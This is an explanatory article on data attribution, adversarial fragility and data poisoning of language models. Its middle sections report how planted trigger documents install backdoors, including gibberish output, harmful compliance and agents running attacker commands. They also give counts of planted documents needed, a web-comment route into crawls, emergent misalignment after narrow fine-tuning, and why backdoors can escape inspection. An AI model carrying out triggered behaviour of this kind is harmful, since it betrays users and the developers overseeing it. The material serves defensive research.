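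The derivation assumes that training has reached the minimum and that the loss is strictly convex, or bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. Logistic regression, which has no hidden layers, can meet these conditions. Koh and Liang tested the estimates on a logistic regression model trained on MNIST, removing each of the 500 most influential training images in turn and retraining. The estimates closely matched the actual changes in loss. They also found that a training image of a 7 could make the model worse at recognising another 7, which a search for similar-looking images would not have revealed.

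### Why the estimates fail on deep networks

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) ran the same kind of test on deeper networks. For the MNIST test image with the highest loss, they compared the estimates for the 40 most influential training images with the results of retraining. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, makes the loss more bowl-shaped.

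| Network | Correlation with weight decay | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network (2,600 weights) | 0.95 | 0.41 |
| LeNet (44,000 weights) | 0.83 | 0.18 |
| ResNet18 | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| ResNet50 | 0.24 | 0.08 |

The pattern was less clear on CIFAR-10, where two VGG networks had higher correlations without weight decay. On ImageNet, the correlations were below 0.15 for both test images tried, but retraining was itself an unreliable reference there. When Basu and colleagues trained the network a little longer on all the images, the loss on one of the test images fell by 0.679. With 1.2 million training images, changes of that size could easily mask the effect of leaving one out. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) likewise concluded in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* that the validation procedures may cause the observed fragility.

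Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, broke the disagreement down into five parts. Three of them come from a difference in what is being compared:

- Retraining from random weights can end at a different minimum, while the formula describes small movements around the present one.
- Damping holds the weights close to where they were.
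- Most networks stop training before they reach a minimum, so retraining changes them whether or not anyone removes an example.

The other two parts, the straight-line approximation and the inexact calculation of $H^{-1}$, are true errors. Bae and colleagues found that the first three parts dominated in every network they studied. They also showed that the formula is a good estimate of a different quantity, the effect of removing the example while keeping the network's predictions close to what they were. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses this reformulation for language models because it makes sense even for networks that have not finished training. The estimate can help to find mislabelled examples, but it doesn't show what a network trained from scratch without them would do.

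Two methods may attribute the same output to different training examples and both be correct, because they can measure different kinds of influence. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, used a model simple enough that they could compute each example's influence exactly. They ranked examples by the effect of one extra gradient step, and then by the effect of re-optimising the model after a tiny change in the example's weight in the loss. The two rankings were nearly uncorrelated. The ranking also changed when they measured the effect on a class's score instead of on the loss.

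### Following a whole training run

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, fix everything random about a training run, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. They then differentiate the final loss back through every training step, which gives the exact rate at which that loss changes as each example is weighted more or less heavily. When they removed random 1% portions of a CIFAR-10 network's training data, the predicted and actual losses had a correlation of 0.96, against 0.25 for earlier methods. When they fine-tuned the language model Gemma-2B, the correlation was 0.97, and earlier methods did no better than chance. The method takes a lot of compute because, as *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) points out, each prediction that someone wants to explain needs its own backward pass through the full training run.

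The method has also failed on a long run. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, trained language models from scratch on web text and arithmetic. In a model with 86 million parameters, the derivative grew by 0.4% to 0.5% for each training step they followed it backwards. Over 30,518 steps, even 0.4% compounds to a factor of about 10⁵³, far above the limit of about 3 × 10³⁸ for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Clipping the derivative kept the numbers finite, but the predictions then correlated with the results of retraining at only about 0.2, which could easily be chance. Over windows of 100 steps in a larger model, the correlation was between 0.86 and 0.99.

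Lee and colleagues also found that the passages that mattered in one run mostly did not matter in another. With a different random seed, batch size or optimiser, the rankings of individual blocks of text had a correlation of at most 0.09 between runs. Patterns for whole kinds of data were much more stable. In one experiment, a model solved none of 200 test problems when all the worked examples were removed, but solved 148 when the same amount of data was removed at random. Removing the arithmetic written as computer code had little effect, and the model still solved 139.

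An example can have high influence without containing what the model learned. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) removed sentences with particular grammatical constructions or facts from the training data and retrained the model to confirm that it had learned these from those sentences. They then checked whether influence functions would find the sentences. The top-scoring examples were relevant on average but did not always contain the construction or fact itself. Influential examples are therefore a good place to start an investigation, but retraining without a whole group of them is still a more convincing test.

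### Planted documents

To measure what an attacker could do, researchers plant examples in the training data and train a model on it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this on 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained half of the models on 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The other half, which all had either 600 million or 2 billion parameters, got half or double that ratio. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 planted documents in which random text followed a trigger phrase, meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

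The measure of success was perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each position. An increase of more than 50 after the trigger meant the text had noticeably broken down. The increase was above 200 at every model size with 250 planted documents, but the attack did not succeed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

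Earlier research had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data. At 0.1%, poisoning the 13-billion-parameter model would take about 155,000 documents of this length, and a model ten times larger, with ten times the data, would need 1.5 million. If an attack instead needs a fixed number of documents, the attacker's work stays the same as models grow, while developers collect text from more places. Adding clean data is then no defence, and filtering is harder because a filter that catches 99% of 25,000 planted documents would still let 250 through.

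Dilution probably does so little because clean documents don't contain the trigger. Their gradients have little effect on what the model writes after the trigger, so training on more clean documents barely weakens the association. Souly and colleagues also note that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the extra clean data.

In a smaller experiment with a 6.9-billion-parameter model, they planted a switch from English to German. The number of planted examples again mattered more than their share of the training data, but the model needed more of them when many appeared in the same training step, so the number of steps that include them may matter as well. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the behaviour, at a rate that depended on how the examples had been arranged.

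The same pattern held in fine-tuning that taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the attack's success rate for a given number of planted examples.

### How the count varies

The number 250 applies to one simple behaviour, and others can need fewer or many more examples. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) found a threshold of about 50 planted examples when fine-tuning models of 1 to 8 billion parameters to comply with harmful requests, using data sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. *SilentCall* (2026) planted a hidden tool call in a 4-billion-parameter agent (a model that can act through other software). In 161 fine-tuning runs, no attack succeeded with fewer than 750 planted examples, even when they made up almost half of the data. Attacks commonly succeeded from about 1,000 examples. Near the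 threshold, success depended on the random seed, and the training loss did not indicate whether the attack had succeeded.

The number of planted examples needed can also vary between models. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), a model with 7 billion parameters needed fewer than one with 1.5 billion. *ToxScreen* (2026) found no simple pattern across models. One attack that planted a misclassification worked almost every time in models of 1 and 4 billion parameters and was still strong at 70 billion, but succeeded only 2% to 15% of the time in Llama-3.1-8B. That model was also the most susceptible to a backdoor that turned off refusals, so one failed attack doesn't show that a model resists poisoning in general.

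Percentages still matter for overall quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured how much poisoning raises a model's perplexity on clean text, without testing any backdoor. They fitted the relative increase with a power law,

$$\Delta\approx C\,\varepsilon^{a},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the data. If everything varies smoothly, $a$ should be 2. In the one-weight model, suppose the clean data average 3 and the planted value is 13. A 1% share moves $w$ by 0.1 and adds 0.005 to the expected loss on clean data, while a 2% share moves it by 0.2 and adds 0.02, four times as much.

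Their language models instead gave non-integer exponents that changed with model size and training time. To explain this, they solved a simpler model in which rare, extreme values carry much of the signal and the learner cuts off values above a limit. The chance of a value above $t$ falls as $t^{-q}$. If the number of dimensions per example stays fixed as the poisoned share shrinks, the exponent is $q/(q+2)$. If data become plentiful first, it is $2-2/q$. With $q=4$, the exponents are 2/3 and 3/2, so halving the poisoned share cuts the damage by 37% and 65% respectively.

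This theory can't confirm or refute the near-constant count, because a model can learn a triggered behaviour without getting noticeably worse on ordinary text. If the exponent were 2/3 and $C$ were 1, a share of 0.00016% would raise perplexity on clean text by only about 0.014%. The theory does cast doubt on using a curve fitted to small models to predict the damage to a large one.

### Planted behaviour after further training

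Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* for agents that operate a computer through typed commands. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, with 0.1% of the text coming from documents planted to make the models run a command chosen by the attacker. They then applied clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning.

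One trigger was a rare string of characters, and the other was an ordinary-looking kind of file path. Hu and colleagues gave each agent 32 attempts at every prompt and counted an attack as successful if any attempt contained the command:

| Parameters | File-path trigger | Rare-string trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

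These figures are much higher than the success rate for a single attempt because they are based on 32 attempts. An average success rate of about 8% per attempt could produce a 92.7% success rate over 32. Even an 8% rate is serious for an agent that many people use all day. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents almost never produced the command, and they matched unpoisoned agents on tests of ability.

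At lower shares the backdoor nearly disappeared. For the 4-billion-parameter agent, success fell from 20.0% in the comparison run to 0.8% at a share of 0.01%, and was 1.4% at 0.0005%. The 0.0005% share corresponds to 2,500 documents and about 500,000 tokens, slightly more text than Souly and colleagues planted. So an amount of text that reliably taught a raw model to write gibberish had very little effect on a finished agent. But Hu and colleagues ran these tests with one random seed and only with the rare string, the weaker of the two triggers, so we don't know how far success would have fallen with the file-path trigger.

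Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how easily outsiders could get text into the training data through comments on web pages. They found comments on 3.4% of the crawled pages they sampled. When they replaced the comments with their own text in saved copies of the pages, 71.9% of the insertions survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those then passed the quality filters. Multiplying the three rates gives 0.13% of documents, so an attacker who chose pages at random would need to try about 186,000 to place 250 documents.

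Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live sites, so the estimate doesn't account for some website defences against automated comments. It also relies on a single set of filters, and other developers may use stricter ones. The same method showed that online advertisements are not a practical route, because their content doesn't appear in the text that crawlers save.

They also trained models on planted text that favoured one company over a competitor. When this text made up 0.1% of the training data, it raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's preference for the favoured company by 19.0 percentage points, but only 2.6 points remained after clean instruction tuning. In a 65-million-parameter model, 7.4 of 18.6 points remained. Larger models lost more of the planted preference, whereas in the agent study they kept more of the planted behaviour. The trigger used in the agent study may explain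 the difference, because clean training can correct how a model answers ordinary questions about companies but contains no examples of what to do after the trigger. Nobody has tested this explanation by planting the same behaviour with and without a trigger.

### Broad effects of narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behavior far beyond the task in its training data, without any trigger. In early 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code and found that the models also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

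*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment in four models with three narrow data sets, and the models gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time. The study examined the models' internal changes with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break activations into features that people can often interpret. Only 7% to 27% of the features shifted, and a small fraction of them accounted for most of the change. Features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and roleplay became more active, while features for refusal, crisis response and empathy became less active. The pattern was clearest in the middle layers.

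Harmless fine-tuning also shifts features, so the share that shifted is not itself a sign of misalignment. The kinds of feature that shifted are more informative, but classifying them depends on people sorting features by hand from short explanations. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes tracking internal measures throughout training and comparing them with matched harmless runs, which would help separate changes linked to misalignment from those any fine-tuning causes.

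There are at least two explanations for why the effect spreads. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the model already has internal directions that correspond to different characters, and fine-tuning makes an unpleasant one more prominent, which would explain why so many different behaviours change together. Minegishi and colleagues, whose work the paper discusses, propose instead that the network stores related features close together, so a gradient step that strengthens one also strengthens its neighbours. This explanation doesn't require characters, because it follows from the formula for a single training step, in which the network's outputs for two inputs with similar gradients change together.

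The two accounts may be hard to tell apart by looking at which features rise, because features that belong to one character could also lie close together. A better test would be to hold the suspected direction fixed during fine-tuning and check whether the broad change still happens. If it does, the direction describes the misaligned model but did not cause the misalignment.

### What inspection can rule out

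Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a buyer sometimes has no practical way to find a backdoor in a trained network, either by testing the network or by examining its weights. In their setting, a dishonest company trains a classifier for a buyer and keeps a secret key that lets it flip the classifier's answer on any input by changing the input slightly. "Undetectable" means that no efficient algorithm without the key can tell the classifier from an honestly trained one. An efficient algorithm is one whose running time grows at most as a fixed power of the problem's size.

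The theorem has two versions, which differ in what the client can see:

| | Client can only send inputs | Client has the weights and training data |
|---|---|---|
| Networks covered | Any classifier | Random Fourier feature models, and ReLU networks with one hidden layer of random weights |
| Assumption | Secure digital signatures exist | Certain lattice problems are hard (Fourier models), or the planted clique problem is hard (ReLU networks) |
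| Guarantee | Client cannot find even one input where the two classifiers differ | Client cannot tell which classifier has the backdoor |

Random Fourier feature models pass the input through randomly chosen waves and train only the final layer. In the full-access version, the company uses the correct algorithm and data but tampers with the random numbers. The proof does not cover deep networks or transformers trained in the usual way, so it is unknown whether someone could hide a backdoor equally well in a large language model's weights.

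Planting documents is also a much weaker attack than the theorem allows, because someone who posts text on the web does not choose the model's random numbers or edit its weights. Goldwasser and colleagues themselves expect data poisoning to usually leave traces, because earlier detectors had found them in networks' activations. Fay and colleagues' topological measurements also changed after backdoor fine-tuning, although not consistently across layers.

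The result limits what tests for adversarial robustness can establish, because a classifier with an undetectable backdoor can look exactly like a robust one even if every input has an adversarial example. Certificates based on Lipschitz bounds remain valid, because no valid certificate can guarantee robustness to a perturbation that activates a backdoor.

One response is to remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss three ways to do so, all with limits:

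- **Verified training.** The company proves that it ran the agreed algorithm with properly random numbers. This costs much more than ordinary training, and doesn't help a client who relies on the company to design the algorithm.
- **Further gradient descent.** The client trains the network a little more. However, the backdoors based on digital signatures can survive this, and whether the full-access ones can is unknown.
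- **Noise at evaluation.** The client adds random noise to each input, as in randomised smoothing. This works if the client knows how large the attacker's changes can be. An attacker who knows about the noise can plan for larger changes, and enough noise to block those may make the classifier useless.

Further training on clean data has had mixed results against backdoors in language models. It slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor of Souly and colleagues, but the file-path backdoor of Hu and colleagues still worked on most prompts after three stages of clean training. Clean training is worth doing, but a developer can't assume that it has removed a backdoor.

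Real attackers also make mistakes that the theorem leaves out. In *SilentCall*, the clean examples kept the behaviour tied to its trigger. When the planted examples outnumbered the clean ones, the backdoor was easy to detect without knowing the trigger. This left a narrow range in which an attacker had enough planted examples to succeed but not so many as to be exposed.

With agents, a defender can also watch for the harmful action itself, since the command has to run whatever the trigger is. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend restricting what an agent may do, asking a person to confirm risky operations and screening commands before they run. These measures don't require knowing how the backdoor works, but they are less useful when the harm is a subtly wrong answer or a hidden flaw in a program.

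Monitors that read a model's internal activity could help with those cases. In the December 2026 update on priorities at Anthropic, Lindsey reports that the company now runs production monitors built on tools that translate internal activity into text, but that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

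## Causes in the data, the number of inputs and the training procedure

Ordinary networks are vulnerable to tiny perturbations even when nobody has tampered with their training data. Researchers have attributed this to the number of inputs, the patterns in the data and the way training sets the weights. Opacity is another common explanation, because a system that nobody understands could easily have unexpected weaknesses. These explanations lead to different predictions about which networks are fragile and which perturbations work, so experiments can help to distinguish between them.

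### The number of inputs

In the linear scorer with 10,000 inputs, a chosen perturbation had a much larger effect than a random one. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) proved that in an untrained network, the effect of the worst perturbation grows as $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs.

A single unit shows why. Engineers usually draw its starting weights at random with a variance proportional to 1/d, so that its output stays about the same size however many inputs it has. If the variance is exactly 1/d and the weights are normally distributed, their average size is about 0.8/√d. An attacker who moves every input by $\varepsilon$ in the more harmful direction shifts the output by

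$$d\cdot\varepsilon\cdot\frac{0.8}{\sqrt d}=0.8\,\varepsilon\sqrt d.$$

With $\varepsilon=8/255$, the shift is about 1.4 for a CIFAR-10 image (3,072 inputs) and 9.7 for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels (150,528 inputs). Weights of order 1/d would keep the shift constant, but the ordinary signal would then shrink towards zero in a deep network.

The proof covers deep ReLU networks, including convolutional ones, but not networks with residual connections. A larger network has more paths from each input to the output, but its starting weights are smaller, and the two effects cancel. Average pooling reduces the gradients. The proof assumes that the weights have a mean of zero and a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to their unit, and that they are independent between layers. It also assumes that each ReLU switches off half of its inputs regardless of the weights.

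The result also depends on keeping the allowed change per pixel fixed as the image grows. If the L2 norm of the change is fixed instead, the sensitivity of the scores doesn't depend on $d$.

To test whether the effect persists after training, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images to up to 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, and trained separate networks for each size. The L1 norm of the loss gradient still grew in proportion to √d, while ordinary accuracy stayed the same. This growth was avoidable, because a network that averaged each block of copies back into one pixel would be as robust on the large images as on the small ones. Stronger adversarial training weakened the dependence on image size and eventually removed it, at about the point where accuracy began to fall.

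Geometric theories start from the data instead. In a high-dimensional cube, almost every point is close to any region that fills at least half of the cube. In 2019, Shafahi and colleagues used this fact to prove that if the images of each class are spread out enough, almost every input has an adversarial example, whatever the classifier. Sutton and colleagues' theorems require a similar condition.

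In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) found that real images badly violate this condition. They estimated the volume of a box around each class and wrote it as $e^{-\lambda n}$, where $n$ is the number of inputs. For photographs of vegetable seeds, the average $\lambda$ rose from 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 × 96. At $\lambda=2.91$, the theorem's guarantee applies only if the mean squared change per pixel exceeds about $\lambda/\pi=0.93$. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a change that large is close to turning every black pixel white and every white pixel black. The attacks in the study needed a mean squared change of less than 0.001.

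The estimate of $\lambda$ uses dozens of altered copies of each photograph, made to get enough images. These copies may make the classes look more compact than they are, but the estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of thousands for the theorem to apply.

They also trained 192 networks on three image collections at four resolutions, and measured the mean squared change needed to fool a network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. Going from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels reduced the change needed by a factor of about 6 to more than 20 for the most robust networks. Forcing a particular wrong answer took a somewhat larger change, but the extra change needed also shrank as resolution rose.

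The experiments confirm that larger images are easier to attack, but they don't confirm the square-root rule. If the rule held and margins stayed the same, the required mean squared change would fall 39-fold between these resolutions. For undefended networks, it fell by a factor of 7 to 28 on food photographs and 8 to 132 when the task was to name the program that had generated an image. Some networks resized every picture to 224 × 224 before processing it, and they too became easier to fool as the original pictures got larger, although their own number of inputs never changed. Perhaps the extra fine detail in sharper pictures matters more than the number of inputs, but Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave the cause open.

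One can check this cause for a given network by training the same design on the same pictures at several resolutions and plotting the L1 norm of the loss gradient against √d. A straight rising line supports the explanation. Repeating the test with pictures enlarged by copying pixels shows how much of the rise remains without added detail.

### Real but fragile patterns

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) argues that much of neural networks' vulnerability to manipulation comes from the data. A network trained for accuracy will use any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns that a tiny perturbation can reverse.

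Suppose a classifier distinguishes cats from dogs by two measurements, shape and texture. Shape averages 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1. Texture averages 0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the variations are normal and independent, the most accurate rule is to compute

$$\text{shape}+40\times\text{texture}$$

and answer "cat" if the total is positive. This rule is right 98.7% of the time, while shape alone would be right 84.1% of the time. But an average cat has a total of 5, and lowering its texture by 0.13 makes the total negative. An attacker would need to change its shape by more than 1 to fool the classifier that uses shape alone.

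Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any number $f(x)$ computed from the input, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels $y=\pm1$, a feature is useful if $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)]$ is positive. Its usefulness under attack, which Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, calls robust usefulness, is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big].$$

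Texture is useful, but its robust usefulness is negative if an attacker can change it by 0.13. Ilyas and colleagues call such features non-robust. In their mathematical model, the classifier also has to separate two normal distributions. Adversarial training in effect treats fragile measurements as noisier than they are, so the classifier relies on them less.

Their main experiment tested whether real networks learn such patterns:

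1. Take a CIFAR-10 training image, such as a dog, and pick a different class, such as "cat".
2. Perturb the image slightly until an ordinary network classifies it as a cat.
3. Label the perturbed image "cat", although it still looks like a dog.
4. Do this for the whole training set, train a new network on the result, and test it on unaltered images with their true labels.

When the wrong labels were random, the new network scored 63.3%, compared with 10% for guessing, although nearly every training label looked wrong to a person. In another version, all images of a given class received the same wrong label. A network that learned the visible shapes would then misclassify almost every test image, but the new network scored 43.7%. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both versions in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

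The patterns that fooled the original network were therefore informative about real images. This also helps explain Szegedy and colleagues' finding that adversarial examples transfer between networks. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the relabelled images, and those that learned more from the images were also fooled more often by the original network's adversarial examples.

Part of the result may have a simpler cause, because a perturbation towards "cat" could add a faint but visible trace of a cat. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, estimated that such traces could account for at least 23.5% accuracy, out of 88%, in the version with random labels. They are a weaker explanation for the version with fixed labels, where the much stronger visible shape points to the wrong answer.

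Researchers also disagree about what the fragile patterns are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many belong to things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, and are not meaningless quirks of the data set. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) proposes a stricter test of usefulness, under which these patterns are useful only if a network can learn good general representations from them alone.

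Removing fragile patterns from the data has had limited success. Ilyas and colleagues built a training set meant to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network uses. Ordinary training on it gave some robustness. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this, robust accuracy at a limit of 3/255 was 42.2%, against 3.7% after training on the original images. At 8/255 it was only 2.0%, while adversarial training gave 61.6%. They found that the network again used fragile patterns. This makes sense if robust features are partly made of fragile ones, since an image of a cat's face also contains its whiskers.

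One can test a particular network for this cause by repeating the relabelling experiment with adversarial examples made for that network. If a new network trained on them classifies unaltered images accurately, the perturbations contain patterns that are informative about the real classes.

### Bugs in a single network

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that a new network learns nothing useful from some adversarial examples. He trained ten more networks on the same task and searched for perturbations that fooled the original network but not the other ten. On CIFAR-10, at an L-infinity limit of 8/255, his search succeeded on 98.6% of images, but only 0.8% of the perturbations produced the same wrong answer in a newly trained network. For ordinary projected gradient descent, the figures were 99.6% and 52.1%.

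He then repeated the relabelling experiment, always using the next class as the wrong label. A network trained on his perturbed images gave the true label 2.5% of the time, compared with 23.7% for one trained on ordinary perturbations. The network trained on his images had learned the visible shapes with their wrong names, and gave the shifted label 75.9% of the time.

Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile patterns to learn. The images are entirely black or white apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. With black as −1 and white as 1, a simple linear rule withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A network trained until it fitted 99.9% of these labels changed its answer on almost every test image after changes of up to 0.01 per pixel. Stopping after one pass through the data gave a robust network, so the damage came from fitting the wrong labels.

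Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. If some do, fixing the bugs won't remove those. I think both sides are right, because their experiments concern different kinds of perturbations and a network can be vulnerable to both.

Crawford and colleagues measured how common bugs are. For each network they attacked, they trained four copies from different random starting weights and compared the copies' average predictions on the original and altered images. They divided this difference by the typical difference in predictions between unaltered images of the two classes. A score near 0 means the alteration barely changed the copies' predictions, so it exploited a bug in the attacked network. A score near 1 means the copies' predictions changed about as much as they would if the image really had changed class.

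| Attack limit | Share of successful attacks scoring below 0.1, ordinary network | Same, adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | 3.5% |

The ordinary network may still have many bugs despite the small share at 8/255. A perturbation that exploits a bug at 1/255 is also allowed at 8/255, but a search with the larger limit tends to find a pattern that the copies share. A high score doesn't prove a pattern in the data, because the copies' common architecture could also give them the same weakness.

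Bugs and shared patterns seem to need different remedies. Sharpness-aware minimisation trains a network to keep its loss low when its weights change slightly. Against attacks of size 1/255, it cut the share of low-scoring attacks from 64.3% to 27.8% and raised robust accuracy from 66.5% to 79.1%. But it left the average change per pixel value needed to exploit shared patterns at 0.013, while adversarial training raised it to 0.051.

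A test for bugs that requires less computation is to subject the altered images to the random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes used in training. The network then returned to the original label for about 86% of the perturbations built not to transfer, but still gave the attacker's label for 95% of ordinary ones.

### False structures

Thesing, Antun and Hansen (2019), in *What do AI algorithms actually learn?*, attribute this sensitivity more to training. They conjecture that training leads a network to learn a "false structure", a rule that agrees with the correct one on the training data but differs from it elsewhere. They think the network learns the false rule because it is simpler, so it takes fewer examples to learn and the optimiser reaches it more easily.

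In one thought experiment, someone learns a foreign word from pictures of fire trucks. Every fire truck picture also contains a small blue line, and no other picture does. The learner cannot tell from the training pictures whether the word means "fire truck", "blue line" or just "line". A learner who settles on "blue line" will do perfectly on test pictures with the same lines but fail if someone erases them.

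In one experiment, the correct label alternated between 0 and 1 across seven intervals of the first input. The second input was a tiny hint, 0.0001 when the label was 1 and 0 otherwise. With the hint, a network learned to rely on it from just seven examples, and still did so with 5,000. Without the hint, 5,000 examples were too few to learn the intervals, but 10,000 were enough. A network of this size could therefore learn the stable rule based on the intervals, but when the hint was available, it learned to use that first.

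Another network was trained on 60 images to tell horizontal from vertical stripes. The vertical ones were brighter by 0.01 per pixel and the horizontal ones darker by the same amount, a difference too small to see. The network classified every new image correctly when the brightness differed in this way, and every image incorrectly when the difference was reversed. It seemed to be classifying images by their total brightness, but its results didn't quite match that rule when the brightness differences were smaller. Thesing and colleagues couldn't say exactly what the network had learned, even in this tiny example.

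These experiments used deliberately planted misleading hints, so they show that training can lead a network to learn a fragile shortcut instead of a stable rule, not that it usually does so on natural images. The conjecture also overlaps with the account of Ilyas and colleagues, because a pattern can be "false" in the sense that it isn't what people mean by a cat and still be a real and useful pattern in photographs of cats. The conjecture adds the claim about simplicity. Testing that claim on natural images would require comparing how many examples a network needs to learn the fragile rule and the stable one.

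Researchers can test whether a given network follows a suspected shortcut by building pairs of inputs on which the shortcut and the intended rule disagree. This test can't find a shortcut that nobody suspects.

### The instability theorem

Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021), in *The Mathematics of Adversarial Attacks in AI*, proved that for some tasks, every network of a chosen size is unstable although a stable network of another size exists. The conditions are:

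- The correct rule belongs to a special collection of functions that sort points with at least two inputs into two classes. The inputs come from distributions built for that rule and for a chosen perturbation size $\varepsilon$.
- The designer fixes the number of layers and their widths $N_1,\dots,N_{L-1}$ in advance, and the units are ReLUs.
- The numbers of training examples $r$ and validation examples $s$ satisfy

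$$r+s\ \ge\ C\max\Big\{p^{-3},\ q^{3/2}\big[(N_1+1)\cdots(N_{L-1}+1)\big]^{3/2}\Big\},$$

where $C$ is a constant, $p$ is the allowed chance that the conclusion fails, and $q$ is the number of examples on which the network will be unstable.

Under these conditions, some network of the chosen size minimises the training loss and classifies every training and validation example correctly. But for any network of that size, a single perturbation smaller than $\varepsilon$, changing at most two inputs, causes errors on at least $q$ of the examples. Some network with different dimensions is correct on all the examples and in a small neighbourhood around each.

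The product in the formula limits how many straight pieces the network's output can have along a line. A network with too few pieces can't follow a rule that alternates too often, but it can still fit the examples by using an unstable hint, much as in the experiment with seven intervals. Better training would not help, because the theorem applies to every setting of the weights. The limitation comes from fixing the network's size before knowing how much data it must fit.

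The theorem requires far more examples than practical networks are trained on. With two hidden layers of 1,000 units and $q=1$, the required number is about a billion times $C$, and with ten such layers it is about 10⁴⁵ times $C$. The guarantee for the stable network is also weak, because the size of the safe neighbourhood falls with the fourth power of the number of examples, so ten times as many examples make it 10,000 times smaller.

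The theorem therefore disproves the idea that fitting the data well always gives a stable network, but it doesn't explain why an ordinary image classifier is fragile. One could test whether limited network size is a cause in practice by training larger versions of a network on the same data and measuring their robust accuracy. If it is, robust accuracy should rise with size, and small versions should be unable to match the larger ones even with adversarial training.

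### Directions the data never vary in

Training can also leave some of a network's weights unchanged. Suppose a linear model has output $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, and $x_2$ is 0 in every training example. With a squared error, the gradient with respect to $w_2$ is proportional to the error times $x_2$, so it is always 0. If $w_2$ starts at 1.5, it stays at 1.5. The model can fit the training data perfectly, but if $x_2$ later becomes 0.2, the output changes by 0.3 because of the initial value of $w_2$, not because of anything learned from the data.

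*Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space* (He, Tsai and Ward, 2022) analyses this effect in linear and ReLU networks. The unused direction can also be a combination of inputs, such as the difference between two neighbouring pixels that are always equal. Training can then adjust only the sum of their weights. If the sum should be 1 and the weights start at 1.5 and −1.5, gradient descent adds 0.5 to each, giving 2 and −1. Raising one pixel by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 then changes the output by 0.3, whereas with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 the output would stay the same.

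This may be why the square-root growth survived training in the enlarged CIFAR-10 images, where the copied pixels in a block were always equal. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found that gradients fell on training images but rose on test images, and suggested that networks revert to roughly their initial behaviour on inputs away from the training data.

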